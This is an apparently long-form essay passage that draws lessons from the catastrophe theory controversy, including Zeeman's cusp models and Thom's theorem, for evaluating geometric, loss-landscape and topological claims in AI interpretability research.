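# Lessons from the catastrophe theory controversy for judging geometric and topological claims in AI interpretability

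## Catastrophe theory and geometric claims about neural networks

Catastrophe theory is a branch of mathematics about sudden change. It studies how the resting states of a system that minimises a smooth function appear, vanish and jump as outside conditions change gradually. The French mathematician René Thom developed it in the 1960s. In the 1970s the British mathematician Christopher Zeeman and others applied it to dog behaviour, riots, wars and stock markets. Critics charged that the mathematics added nothing to these applications.

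A similar doubt now applies to some research on neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. Interpretability research explains what a neural network computes by examining its internals. It is needed because engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out. Many interpretability researchers describe what they find in geometric terms, as loops, curved surfaces, valleys and holes. More mathematicians may soon join them. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) invites algebraists to work out what a learned concept is, and analysts and geometers to work out which of many possible solutions training selects.

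A geometric description of a network does not always add to what researchers know about it. A loop in a plot may be part of how the network computes its answer, or it may be a by-product of the method used to draw the plot. Describing the loop may also just restate in grander terms something researchers already knew. The catastrophe theory dispute is a good case for learning to tell these possibilities apart, partly because it is old and partly because its central mathematics is small enough to work through in full.

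### The catastrophe machine

Zeeman invented a toy that demonstrates the theory, and his 1976 *Scientific American* article, *Catastrophe Theory*, describes how to make it from cardboard and rubber bands. A cardboard disk turns freely on a pin that holds its centre to a board. Two rubber bands, each about as long unstretched as the disk is wide, are attached to a single point near the rim. The far end of one band is fixed to the board, outside the disk. The user holds the far end of the other and moves it slowly around on the opposite side of the disk.

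Most movements of the hand turn the disk slightly and smoothly. At certain positions, though, a tiny further movement makes the disk swing suddenly from one side to the other. These positions form a diamond with inward-curving sides and four sharp points.

The stretched bands store energy, and for a fixed hand position the amount depends on the angle of the disk. This energy is an example of a potential, the function that a theorist assumes a system minimises. Friction slows the disk until it rests at an angle where the energy is at a minimum and a small turn either way would raise it. That angle is a stable equilibrium. An angle of maximum energy is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one, like a pencil standing on its tip. The two numbers that give the hand's position on the board are the control parameters, which are outside conditions that someone varies slowly so that the disk has time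 to settle before the hand moves on.

The jump can be explained by plotting the energy as a curve over all possible angles of the disk. While the hand is outside the diamond, the curve has one trough and the disk sits at the bottom. When the hand crosses into the diamond, a second trough forms, with a hump between it and the first. The second trough deepens as the hand moves on and eventually becomes the deeper of the two, but the hump keeps the disk in the first. The disk swings into the second trough only when the hand leaves the diamond on the far side, because the first trough and the hump then merge and disappear.

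When the hand moves back, the disk jumps back only after the hand has crossed the whole diamond again and reached the opposite border. This is hysteresis, in which a jump happens at different settings depending on the direction of change.

Zeeman uses the term "dynamic" for whatever carries the state into a trough and holds it there. In the machine, anyone can observe the dynamic by pushing the disk away from its resting angle, letting go and watching it spring back. Every part of the theory corresponds to something visible or measurable in the machine, so the machine is a useful standard of comparison for less tangible cases.

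### The cusp, worked out

A single formula captures the machine's behaviour near a tip of the diamond where two stable states are possible. Let *x* be the state, which for the machine is the angle of the disk measured from a balanced position. Let *a* and *b* be the two control parameters. The potential is

V(x) = x⁴/4 − ax²/2 − bx.

The fourth-power term comes from the setting where the two bands pull exactly against each other. e-MATH's *The Catastrophe Machine* uses a small-angle approximation to show that the energy near the balanced position then grows as the fourth power of the angle. The other two terms represent the effect of moving the hand away from that setting.

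Equilibria lie where the slope of V is zero:

x³ − ax − b = 0.

A cubic equation like this has one real solution or three, apart from borderline cases. Whether a solution is a trough or a hump depends on the second derivative, 3x² − a, which is positive in a trough and negative on a hump. The number of states changes where a trough and a hump meet, and at such a point both expressions are zero. The second gives a = 3x². Putting that into the first gives b = x³ − 3x³ = −2x³. Then 4a³ and 27b² both equal 108x⁶, so the border between one stable state and two is

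4a³ = 27b².

Plotted with *a* along one axis and *b* along the other, this is a pair of curves that meet in a sharp point at a = b = 0. The point gives the cusp its name. Inside the curves, where 4a³ is greater than 27b², there are two stable states with an unstable one between them; outside there is one state, and it is stable. (Sign conventions vary. Robbin (2013), in *Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market*, puts plus signs in the potential, so the border there reads 4a³ + 27b² = 0.)

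When *a* = 3, the border condition becomes 108 = 27*b*², so the border lies at *b* = 2 and *b* = −2. Suppose the system starts in the lower of its two states at *b* = 0, and *b* then rises.

| *b* | Lower state | Hump | Upper state | Height of hump above lower state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.73 | 0 | 1.73 | 2.25 |
| 1 | −1.53 | −0.35 | 1.88 | 0.78 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

As b rises to 2, the lower state moves gradually from −1.73 to −1, a distance of 0.73, while the hump that keeps it in place shrinks to nothing. At b = 2 the cubic factors into (x + 1)²(x − 2), so the only other equilibrium is x = 2, and the state suddenly jumps there, a distance of 3.

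If *b* then falls again, the state follows the upper trough down from 2, through 1.73 at *b* = 0, to 1 at *b* = −2, and only then drops to −2. For any *b* strictly between −2 and 2, the state depends on the system's earlier states as well as on the controls.

With *a* = −3 there is a single equilibrium for every value of *b*, and raising *b* from 0 to 2 moves the state smoothly from 0 to about 0.6. So *a* determines whether jumps are possible, and *b* pushes the state one way or the other. Zeeman calls *a* the splitting factor and *b* the normal factor. When a piece of card is held between the fingers, squeezing the ends (the splitting factor) makes it bow upward or downward, and pressing on an upward bow (the normal factor) eventually snaps it down.

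The system can also move from one state to the other without jumping. Suppose it starts in the lower state at a = 3 and b = −1, where *x* is −1.88. If *a* falls to −3, then *b* rises to 1, and then *a* returns to 3, *x* moves continuously to 1.88, because the controls go round the tip of the cusp instead of across it. Zeeman gives the physical example of a liquid, which can become a gas without boiling if temperature and pressure follow a suitable route.

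The worked example assumes that the system stays in its trough until the trough disappears. If it always moved to the deepest trough, a rule that Zeeman calls Maxwell's convention, then at a = 3 the jump would come at b = 0 in both directions and there would be no hysteresis. Water ordinarily behaves this way, boiling and condensing at the same temperature, though careful experimenters can heat it well past its boiling point before it turns to vapour. The potential has the same form in both cases, so a claim of hysteresis also requires a separate check of the rule for how the system moves.

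### Thom's classification theorem

This formula drew interest outside mathematics because a theorem of Thom's made it seem to apply to far more than a cardboard disk. The theorem concerns systems that come to rest at a minimum of a smooth potential, with no more than four control parameters varying. Generically, the ways in which the equilibria of such a system can merge and vanish fall into seven types, which Zeeman lists as follows.

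| Type | Control parameters | State variables involved |
|---|---|---|
| Fold | 1 | 1 |
| Cusp | 2 | 1 |
| Swallowtail | 3 | 1 |
| Butterfly | 4 | 1 |
| Hyperbolic umbilic | 3 | 2 |
| Elliptic umbilic | 3 | 2 |
| Parabolic umbilic | 4 | 2 |

Surprisingly, the limit of four applies to the number of controls, not the size of the system. The state may consist of a billion numbers, but near one of these points all but one or two of them contribute only squared terms, which play no part in the jump. With two controls, nothing more complicated than a cusp can occur generically. The list grows with the number of controls and, according to *Metaplectic Geometrical Optics* (2022), stays finite only up to five. With more than five controls, some potentials contain ratios that no smooth change of coordinates can alter, so a finite list cannot cover every case.

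A property is "generic", or typical, if a small disturbance does not destroy it. Poston and Woodcock (1973), in *Zeeman's Catastrophe Machine*, compare the exceptions to balancing a pin on its point, a possibility that everyone ignores in practice. The cusp formula contains such an exception. If *b* is exactly zero and *a* rises from below zero to above it, the single stable state at x = 0 splits symmetrically into two. If *b* is 0.01 instead, the original state drifts upward without splitting, and a second stable state appears separately, near x = −0.17, when *a* reaches about 0.088. A model with one control and a perfectly symmetrical split is therefore not generic, unless something in the system enforces the symmetry.

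The theorem is also local. It describes a potential near one equilibrium at one setting of the controls, but doesn't guarantee how far that description extends. In Zeeman's machine, each tip of the diamond is a cusp, but the whole diamond is not on the theorem's list. Zeeman found its outline by moving the rubber band and marking where the jumps occurred.

Finally, the theorem identifies each type only up to a smooth change of coordinates. By Robbin's definition, two potentials are equivalent if one turns into the other when you smoothly relabel the controls, smoothly relabel the state (in a way that may depend on the controls) and add any smooth function of the controls alone. Robbin admits to having no good formula for the energy in the elastic bands, but the choice hardly matters, because two candidate formulas are equivalent if one deforms into the other and every formula along the way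 is generic. Such a relabelling can change the numbers in the worked example, so the jump at b = 2 could be at any other value. It preserves the pattern of two stable states on one side of a cusp-shaped border and one on the other. Thom's theorem alone therefore can't give the load at which a particular beam snaps, because an engineer needs that beam's actual potential to calculate it.

### Parameters, layers, activations and features

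A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. The calculation runs in stages called layers. A language model takes in a piece of text and outputs a list of probabilities for the next word or fragment of a word. To do this, it converts each word into a list of numbers, which each layer revises and passes on. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, a layer adds its result to the existing numbers instead of replacing them.

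An activation is the list of numbers that a network produces at one layer for one input. If the list had three entries, you could plot it as a point in three-dimensional space. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, too many to picture, but distance and direction still have exact meanings in a space with that many dimensions. A thousand inputs produce a cloud of a thousand points.

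A training program sets a neural network's parameters by running the network on examples, computing a number for how wrong its outputs are (the loss), and changing every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps a very large number of times. The loss landscape is the loss plotted as a height above the space of the network's parameters. In *Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) explains that a trained network is a single point in parameter space and training is a path to that point.

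Parameter space and activation space are easy to confuse because researchers talk about points, directions and dimensions in both. A trained network is one point in parameter space, whatever text it is given, and it produces a new point in activation space for each input.

A neural network's loss is like the energy in the catastrophe machine's rubber bands, and its parameters are like the angle of the disk. The analogy is incomplete, because the troughs of the cusp potential are isolated points, while in large networks, Shirodkar notes, the parameter settings that fit the data equally well form continuous families. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example with two parameters, *u* and *v*, and an error of (u + v)². Raising one parameter and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the error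 unchanged, so the bottom of this valley is a line. None of Thom's seven types looks like that, and researchers who study such valleys use different mathematics, called singular learning theory.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations, such as the language of a text or whether a sentence is praise. The simplest hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that the property is more strongly present the further an activation lies along that direction. Usage varies, however, and Barez and colleagues apply the word "feature" to the geometric structure itself. They require that the structure both predict the concept and have a causal effect on related behaviour, so reporting a feature in their sense means making both a geometric and a causal claim. They also warn that finding one such structure does not rule out others.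 For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

### Three kinds of geometric claim

Some claims are about the shape of activations. The researcher keeps the parameters fixed, varies the input and describes the resulting cloud of points, including which points are close together and whether they lie along a line or a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, the average activations for the days of the week lie in order around a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. Such a description doesn't require a potential or a minimum, so Thom's theorem doesn't apply to it unless someone supplies them. The description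 also doesn't show whether the network uses the loop. The paper opens with this question, which closer observation of the cloud would not have settled.

Claims about the shape of the loss landscape concern how the loss changes when the data stay fixed and the parameters vary. For example, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reviews the claim that paths of low loss connect the separate minima that training finds. Nobody can survey a landscape with a billion dimensions, so researchers sample it. One common method, which Ji and colleagues describe, averages the loss over many parameter settings picked at random close to the trained ones. Claims of this kind are mostly about parameter settings that the trained network does not have, so a further argument is needed to explain what the network does with a particular sentence. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that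 measurements of the landscape cannot by themselves identify which computation a change in its shape reflects.

Topological claims are about properties that survive stretching and bending, such as the number of connected pieces and holes. A circle is topologically the same as a long thin oval but different from a line segment. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, report that in four language models the pieces and loops in clouds of activations change most during the earliest stages of fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model). A finite set of points has no loops, so a researcher has to join points that lie within some chosen distance of each other, and the number of loops depends on that distance. Persistent homology, the method in the paper's title, tracks the count across all distances.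 Researchers still have to choose which features to count. *HOLE* (2025) presents a tool that counts only connected pieces, on the grounds that differences between classes of input show up mainly in how clusters form and merge.

The three kinds overlap, and one result can contain claims of more than one kind. The claim that low-loss paths connect separate minima is about the loss landscape, but it is also topological because it concerns connectedness. The weekday result contains a topological claim, that the points form a ring with one hole, and a claim about shape, that distances along the ring match the differences between the model's answers. These claims need different evidence, because stretching the ring into a long thin oval would leave the first true but might well make the second false.

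## How applied catastrophe theory rose and what its critics said

René Thom had won the Fields Medal in 1958 and was already famous among mathematicians when he published his book on catastrophe theory in 1972. The book, titled *Structural Stability and Morphogenesis* in English, is largely about how an embryo develops from a shapeless mass of cells into an animal.

Deakin (2006), a mathematician who reviewed Thom's book early and came to know him, recalls in *History of Mathematics* that Thom wanted to classify living forms, cared much less about measuring them, and did not expect biology to become more like physics. Thom was inspired by structuralism, an approach in linguistics and anthropology that studies the relations between things more than the things themselves. Deakin's example is the marriage rules of the Kariera people of north-western Australia, who have four clans. A Karimera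 man marries a Palyeri woman and their children are Burung, while a Burung man's children are Karimera. Together the rules form a small algebraic structure called a permutation group. An anthropologist who works out the group can describe Kariera society compactly and compare it with others, but still doesn't know why the Kariera follow these rules and another people follow different ones. Thom hoped for similar descriptions in embryology.

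This brought him into conflict with Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. Thom rejected the idea that the genetic code explains how an embryo takes shape. He compared it to thinking that anyone who deciphers the alphabet of an unknown language can understand the language. Crick decided that Thom did not understand how science worked. Deakin sides with Crick on the biology, because genes can turn on and off at particular times, which is how a code can direct development. Thom's general view of what an explanation should look like had led him to dismiss a mechanism that turned out to be real.

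### What Zeeman promised and what he conceded

Christopher Zeeman was more ambitious about applications. He also gave the theory its dramatic name, according to Rosser's *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (2003). By 1976 *Newsweek* had covered the theory, and Thom had inspired a film by Jean-Luc Godard, as Solving for Pattern's *On René Thom, attractors, and metaphors* (2014) mentions. Rosser suspects that a theory of sudden change appealed to people partly because food and oil prices had just jumped and radical politics was prominent.

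In his *Scientific American* article that year, Zeeman argued that the calculus of Newton and Leibniz suits smooth change, whereas biology and the social sciences are full of abrupt changes. He wrote that catastrophe theory could give these "inexact" sciences a mathematical language. He offered cusp models of aggressive dogs, territorial fish, quarrels, self-pity, war and the stock market.

Zeeman's most elaborate example was a model of anorexia nervosa, which he developed with the psychotherapist J. Hevesi. The model uses the butterfly catastrophe, with hunger, abnormal attitudes to food, loss of self-control and reassurance as its four control parameters. In the later phase of the illness, a patient alternates between fasting and gorging, like a system jumping back and forth across a cusp. Raising the fourth control creates a third stable state between the other two. Zeeman took this control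 to be the reassurance that Hevesi gave patients in a trance, and the new state to be their way back to normal eating. He reported that in a survey of 1,000 anorexic patients, only Hevesi's described themselves as completely cured. This is some evidence that the therapy worked, but it hardly supports the butterfly model, since reassurance might help patients whether or not their behaviour follows the butterfly surface.

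Zeeman acknowledged some of the limits of his behavioural models. He called them "phenomenological", meaning that they described behaviour without yet explaining it. They only moved the question of why a dog attacks or flees to a more abstract level. An explanation would need a dynamic that governs the dog's behaviour as friction and rubber bands govern the motion of the cardboard disk. Zeeman looked for one in the brain, where he supposed that moods were stable states of networks of neurons, but he admitted that nobody knew the mechanism. He also admitted that some brain activity cycles instead of settling down, and that the seven elementary catastrophes do not cover jumps between cycles. He looked forward to experimenters testing the models over the coming decade, and wrote that nobody could judge the method until they had.

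Zeeman was less careful elsewhere in the article. He stated Thom's theorem with its conditions, but then left them out when he concluded that whenever a continuously changing force has an abrupt effect, "the process must be described by a catastrophe". That doesn't follow, because nobody had shown that a stock exchange or a quarrelling couple minimises a smooth potential.

### The dispute becomes public

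Sussmann, the leading critic, wrote about the subject at length in *Catastrophe theory* (1975), published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*. A year later he published what he called a preliminary critical study. By February 1977 he and Raphael Zahler were circulating a much longer critique as a Rutgers University preprint. Gina Kolata, a reporter for *Science*, interviewed experts and published an article that year titled "Catastrophe Theory: The Emperor Has No Clothes". Zahler and Sussmann also made their case in *Nature*. The full critique, a hundred pages long, appeared in *Synthese* in 1978.

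In the same year Smale (1978), another Fields medallist, reviewed a 675-page volume of Zeeman's papers and was unimpressed by the claims for social science. According to Today in Science History's *Catastrophe Theory Quotes*, he noted that an announcement of a Zeeman lecture had quoted a description of catastrophe theory as the most important development in mathematics since calculus. Smale was not hostile to the mathematics. He had been in close contact with Thom and Zeeman, Rosser reports, and he encouraged the economist Hal Varian to study the theory, which Varian later used in an influential model of business cycles.

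Zeeman and several others replied in *Nature* before the end of 1977. One was the physicist Berry, who had used the theory to predict patterns of focused light and had confirmed the predictions by experiment (*In support of catastrophe theory*, 1977). Zahler answered the letters in *Catastrophe theory reply* (1978). Poston then complained, in *On deducing the presence of catastrophes* (1978), that the letters had exposed many errors and misquotations in the original attack and that Zahler's answer contained new ones. For example, he wrote that the critics had attacked the first paper in a series on denaturation, the process in which a large biological molecule loses its shape, without knowing of two later papers that had already met their objections. In 1979 someone published a satire of the critics under the names Fussbudget and Snarler.

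### Six charges and the replies to them

*A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978) reduced the long critique to six charges and used a model of war by Zeeman and C. A. Isnard as its main example. Ian Stewart, a mathematician at Warwick, where Zeeman also worked, wrote the fullest reply. He wrote it for Johnson and Lacher's *Catastrophe Theory: State of the Art and Potential Applications* (1983), a report for the US Office of Naval Research.

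**One objection was that the models only restate that sudden changes happen.** A modeller who already knows that people lose their tempers can choose a surface with a fold in it and then read the loss of temper off the fold. Stewart replied that this objection would count against any curve fitted to data. For a single piece of wire, Ohm's law adds nothing to the measurements, but it also holds for other wires, and it led to the idea of electrical resistance, which physicists could then compare between materials. Similarly, biologists can't compare the size of a hysteresis loop between species until someone has noticed that there is a loop. This is a good defence of models fitted to measurements, but a much weaker one of the self-pity model, for which Zeeman's article gave no measurements.

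**The applications use no deep mathematics.** If this charge is right, Thom's theorem is decorative mathematics, which an author can remove from an argument without weakening its conclusion. The history partly supports the charge. Most applications in economics used only the fold and the cusp, and Rosser points out that the mathematician Hassler Whitney had described both in 1955. Once a modeller has assumed a cusp, finding where the jumps occur takes only the algebra of a cubic equation.

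Critics had objected that aggression is too complicated to plot on a single axis. Stewart replied that if aggression depends on only two controls, Thom's theorem reduces even a thousand measures of it to a single combination near a typical jump. A modeller can therefore deduce the single axis before drawing the surface. But Stewart conceded that the theorem's practical importance was "less than clear", because an experimenter must first hold every other influence constant, which physicists can do with a copper wire but no one has yet managed with a dog.

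**Critics argued that Thom's theorem is useless to modellers.** Sussmann and Zahler argued, as Rosser recounts, that some surface will fit any set of points, so local measurements can never establish the overall shape. Rosser thinks this argument is too broad, because it would also rule out most of the curved relationships that economists estimate from data. It is harder to dismiss the narrower criticism that a modeller can't use the theorem alone to predict where a jump will occur, just as an engineer can't use it alone to predict when a beam will snap.

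Stewart conceded that the theorem does not list every possible kind of discontinuity, and wrote that people who thought it did had misunderstood articles for a lay audience. Zeeman's own article had made that misunderstanding easy. The theorem does show that some forms are more basic than others, which makes them sensible ones to try first. On this view, a modeller who picks a cusp is making an educated guess that has to be supported with data.

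**The hypotheses are ambiguous or far-fetched.** Zeeman, for example, admitted that the splitting factor in his stock market model was hard to identify, and suggested that it "might be related to" the share of stock that speculators hold. Two economists could therefore measure quite different things and both claim to be testing his model. Stewart argued in defence that all social science has trouble defining and measuring variables, and that physicists had also taken a long time to get heat and temperature right. But he agreed that few of the models had been adequately tested. Many were "off-the-cuff" suggestions by newcomers to catastrophe theory, or by mathematicians new to the social sciences.

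**Critics said the theory helped neither qualitatively nor quantitatively.** By Rosser's account, they thought the purely qualitative models were useless and the quantitative ones were badly done. Stewart replied by distinguishing two uses of the theory. A physicist starts from equations that already describe the system and deduces the catastrophe from them. A social scientist usually has no such equations and proposes a catastrophe because the observations look like one. Stewart considered the physical applications "successful and sound" and complained that some critics had ruled out even those. But Sussmann and Zahler, according to Rosser, accepted that the theory could be useful in physics and engineering, so the two sides were closer on that point than the tone of the dispute suggests.

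**Better and simpler tools exist.** Stewart thought that the usual tools of social science were simple in the wrong way, because they look for straight lines. He gave this example:

| *x* | −5 | −4 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *y* | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The points lie exactly on a half-circle, yet the correlation between *x* and *y* is zero, because correlation measures how well a straight line fits. A statistician can fix this by transforming *x* first, but no transformation of the controls will work for a cusp. A single setting of the controls can allow two stable states, so a formula that gives one answer per setting must miss one of them.

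That is a fair point against linear statistics, but the alternatives to catastrophe theory were not all linear. Economists had known since the nineteenth century that a market can have several equilibria. Rosser notes that a model with several equilibria can produce sudden jumps without meeting all the requirements of Thom's theorem. A modeller who only wants to represent a jump therefore often doesn't need to meet them all.

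### Between the two camps

John Guckenheimer, a mathematician, was among those who wrote to *Nature* in 1977, but Rosser counts his 1978 article on the controversy as one of the more balanced accounts. In 1973, before the public quarrel, Guckenheimer had objected on technical grounds that the theory does not allow time to be one of the controls. This was awkward for Zeeman, who had defended the limit of four controls partly on the grounds that the world has three dimensions of space and one of time. Thom replied that a catastrophe could be part of a larger system that includes time. Rosser accepts this in principle but thinks it would be very hard to check in practice.

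Deakin, who published a long assessment of the debate in 1980, distinguished the mathematical theory from the controversial method of applying it. In 2006 he wrote that Crick had won the argument over the genetic code but that Thom had not lost the wider one. He argued that living things and societies involve so many interacting variables that simple and accurate predictive models of them will probably never exist. If so, a mathematical account of them will have to be qualitative, as Thom wanted. Even if Deakin is right about prediction, his argument supports using some kind of qualitative mathematics, not necessarily the seven elementary catastrophes.

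### Thom and Zeeman part company

The critics' attack on badly made quantitative models divided the two founders, because nearly all of those models were Zeeman's. The two had already disagreed in print, and the proceedings of a 1974 meeting at Warwick include Thom's paper "Answer to Christopher Zeeman's Reply". Zeeman wanted experimenters to test the models, while Thom was more interested in philosophy. In 1975 Thom wrote that the theory favoured a view of the world as a continual battle between "archetypes". The Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold, who extended Thom's classification, referred to the "mysticism" of catastrophe theory.

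In a 1983 passage that Rosser quotes, Thom conceded that the main criticism was "in essence well founded" and the models were inadequate in practice. He still defended the purely qualitative theory as a way of understanding reality and classifying similar situations. The concession weakened his position less than it would have weakened Zeeman's, because Thom had never promised predictions, and one of his later books is titled *To Predict is not to Explain*.

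The philosopher Boutot (1993) made a similar defence in *Catastrophe theory and its critics*. He granted that the theory's practical results were limited but argued that they were not the only standard, because the theory pointed towards a science more concerned with understanding the world than with acting on it. His argument has some merit, since people do value explanations they can't use, but a claim to understanding must also be possible to disprove. A catastrophe model that fits any sudden change doesn't meet this requirement, unlike the Kariera marriage rules, which a single child in the wrong clan would contradict.

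### Which charges held

Rosser reviewed the controversy twenty years after Thom's concession. He had published work of this kind himself and extended Zeeman's stock market model, so he was not neutral, but he upholds much of the criticism. He agrees that the models relied too heavily on qualitative argument and that some attempts to quantify them were spurious. For example, he finds most of the criticism of Zeeman's prison riot study valid. He also agrees that many economic models lack a true potential function, which he considers a serious problem.

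He rejects other complaints. Critics objected that some of the theory's key papers had first appeared in unrefereed conference proceedings, which he thinks looks petty in retrospect. They also objected that the seven catastrophes are only a few of the possible kinds of sudden change. He agrees that this is true, but considers it an objection only to the view that the theory explains everything.

Rosser criticizes the attack on Zeeman's stock market model most harshly. In his account, the model has two kinds of trader: fundamentalists, who buy a stock when its price is below what they think it is worth, and chartists, who buy because the price is rising. The more the chartists dominate, the more likely a crash becomes. Zahler and Sussmann called this unscientific because the chartists did not have rational expectations, meaning they did not make the best possible forecasts from the information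 they had. Many economists in 1977 assumed that people did. That assumption looked weaker after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22 percent in a day, and models with several kinds of trader are now common.

So the critics were wrong about the traders, but it is less clear that this vindicates the cusp model. Later economists developed Zeeman's economic idea, but Rosser himself notes that few of the newer models use catastrophe theory explicitly. Someone who thought the mathematics was decorative would have expected roughly this.

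Rosser concludes that the reaction against catastrophe theory went too far. By 2003, hardly any paper in a leading economics journal had mentioned the theory for a decade, and he thought an ambitious young economist would not dare to. Mathematicians were less contemptuous of it, partly because they had expected less from it. Rosser makes a good case that economists should not have abandoned sound mathematics because of its worst applications, but his case that the social models succeeded is weaker, since he can point to only a few attempts to estimate one from economic data.

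### Questions for interpretability papers

The table turns each serious charge into a question about a geometric claim in interpretability, using the loop of weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B as the example. It leaves out the complaint about unrefereed proceedings, because where a paper appeared is weak evidence of whether its geometry is right.

| Charge against catastrophe theory | Question for an interpretability paper | The weekday loop |
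|---|---|---|
| Thom's theorem is uninformative for applications | Do the assumptions of the theorem hold for this network, and does the result follow from it? | Thom's theorem can't support the loop, because nobody has supplied a potential. |
| The models only restate that jumps exist | What result would have shown the claim to be wrong? | Monday could have been closer to Thursday than to Tuesday. |
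| The hypotheses are ambiguous and the numbers spurious | Would another team measure the same quantity? | Do the days keep their order in other sentences and at other layers? |
| Simpler tools exist | Does a simpler description, or data without the structure, give the same pattern? | Would seven unrelated words also appear to form a loop? |
| The theory helps neither qualitatively nor quantitatively | Does the geometry predict what happens when a researcher changes the network? | Does moving an activation from Monday's place to Tuesday's change the answer to match? |
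| No deep result is used | Which conclusion would fail without the mathematics? | Does the loop add anything to a list of which days are neighbours? |

Interpretability researchers have less excuse than Zeeman for leaving such questions open. Stewart could fairly argue that nobody can hold everything else about a dog constant, but a researcher with access to a neural network's parameters can copy the network exactly, run it repeatedly on the same sentence, and change one activation while holding the others fixed.

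## Check that the theorem's assumptions hold

Zeeman drew the same pleated surface above a cusp for his catastrophe machine and for an angry dog. He derived the machine's surface from the energy in its rubber bands, but inferred the dog's from its behaviour. Konrad Lorenz, who studied animal behaviour, had proposed that a dog's open mouth indicates rage and its flattened ears indicate fear, so Zeeman used rage and fear as the control parameters. A dog that is both angry and frightened usually attacks or flees and rarely does anything in between. Zeeman wrote that one can "deduce the shape of the entire surface" from that fact.

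The deduction applies to the dog only if its behaviour settles at a local minimum of some quantity, as the machine settles at a local minimum of its energy. In place of energy, Zeeman used a curve showing how likely each behaviour is, with peaks corresponding to the troughs in the machine's energy. But this curve doesn't determine how the dog switches between behaviours. A dog that chose at random between attacking and fleeing would have the same two peaks but no hysteresis.

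The first check on a claimed jump is whether someone deduced it from equations that already described the system or assumed it because the behaviour looked right. Stewart separated physical from social applications in this way, but put parts of ecology and biochemistry nearer to physics because biologists there have equations to start from. An assumed model may still be correct, but its author can't cite Thom's theorem as evidence for it, because the theorem's conditions are among the author's assumptions.

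Like the physicist, neural network researchers have the complete equations for their system, because the network and its training procedure are both programs. They could in principle deduce any jump they claim to see from those equations, but they often infer it from a graph, as Zeeman did in his model of dog aggression.

### What Thom's theorem requires

**A potential.** A system with one state variable always has a potential, because any smooth rule for how fast one number changes is the slope of some curve. With two or more variables, most rules have none. For a potential to exist, a small rise in *x* must alter the rate of change of *y* exactly as much as an equal rise in *y* alters the rate of change of *x*. Foxes and rabbits fail this test because more rabbits make the fox population grow, while more foxes make the rabbit population shrink. The two populations can rise and fall in cycles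 without ever settling.

Zeeman's idea that moods are stable states of the brain has the same problem. A state is an attractor if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. Every isolated minimum of a potential is an attractor for a system that moves downhill, but a system can have attractors without a potential. The simplest models of neurons have a potential only if each neuron affects its neighbour as strongly as the neighbour affects it, and most connections between real neurons carry signals in only one direction. So even if moods are attractors, Thom's list may not cover the jumps between them.

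Rosser reports that the economist Hans-Walter Lorenz suggested a weaker requirement. The system may only need a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path the system takes, even if the system does not move in the direction of steepest descent. Rosser thinks many economic models would meet this requirement, but that nobody can generally show that a purely qualitative model does, because checking that a quantity always falls requires equations.

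One assumption is that the system descends to a minimum, losing energy so fast, as Poston and Woodcock put it, that one can safely ignore the time it spends settling. Training a neural network can violate this assumption. The loss is a potential and training moves downhill, but it does so in steps of finite size. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature *k*, a step of size *s* multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − *sk*. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 5, each step halves the distance. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step overshoots and lands further away on the other side. Training can therefore leave a minimum that still exists, which never happens in the catastrophe machine.

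**Genericity.** A perfectly symmetrical split is generic only if something enforces the symmetry, which is often the case in a neural network. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the output. A researcher who finds a symmetrical split in a network may therefore need the version of the theory for symmetrical systems instead of the original seven types. Stewart's 1983 overview lists this version among the theory's extensions.

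**Few effective controls.** If two controls reduce a thousand measures of aggression to one, as Stewart argued, then almost any combination of those measures should show the same jump. A small example shows why. Add two more state variables, *y* and *z*, to the cusp potential:

V = x⁴/4 − ax²/2 − bx + (y − x)²/2 + (z + 2x)²/2.

At an equilibrium the last two terms are zero, so *y* = *x* and *z* = −2*x*, and *x* obeys the same cubic equation as before. When *a* = 3 and *b* passes 2, *x* jumps from −1 to 2, so *y* rises by 3 and *z* falls by 6. An experimenter could therefore find the same cusp by measuring *y* or *z*, without knowing about *x*.

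So the dog model's single axis is defensible. This defence assumes that the dog has a potential and only two controls, but hunger, pain or a familiar voice might each be a third. Stewart also thought that an experimenter should show the reduction explicitly where possible, and nobody had done that for a dog.

**Time is not one of the controls.** The state has to settle at each setting of the controls before they change, but time passes whether or not it has settled. Rosser even writes that models with time as an explicit independent variable "are not really catastrophe theory models". Many graphs of neural network training plot training steps on the horizontal axis. A sudden drop on such a graph may be a fast stretch of an ordinary descent, like a ball reaching a steeper part of a hill, with no trough appearing or vanishing.

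### Singular learning theory and the learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for statistical models whose minima form continuous valleys, a case Thom's theorem does not cover. Interpretability researchers use singular learning theory to argue that networks acquire their abilities in distinct stages. Watanabe's central results are theorems, so we can check them the same way, by identifying their assumptions and asking whether neural network training meets them.

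The theorems concern the Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over all the parameter settings a network could have. Bayes' rule multiplies each setting's prior probability, which represents how plausible the setting was before any data arrived, by the probability that the network with that setting gives to the observed data. It then scales the results to add up to one. If *L* is the average loss per example and there are *n* examples, the multiplier is e^(−nL). Settings with a low loss gain probability, and they gain more as *n* grows.

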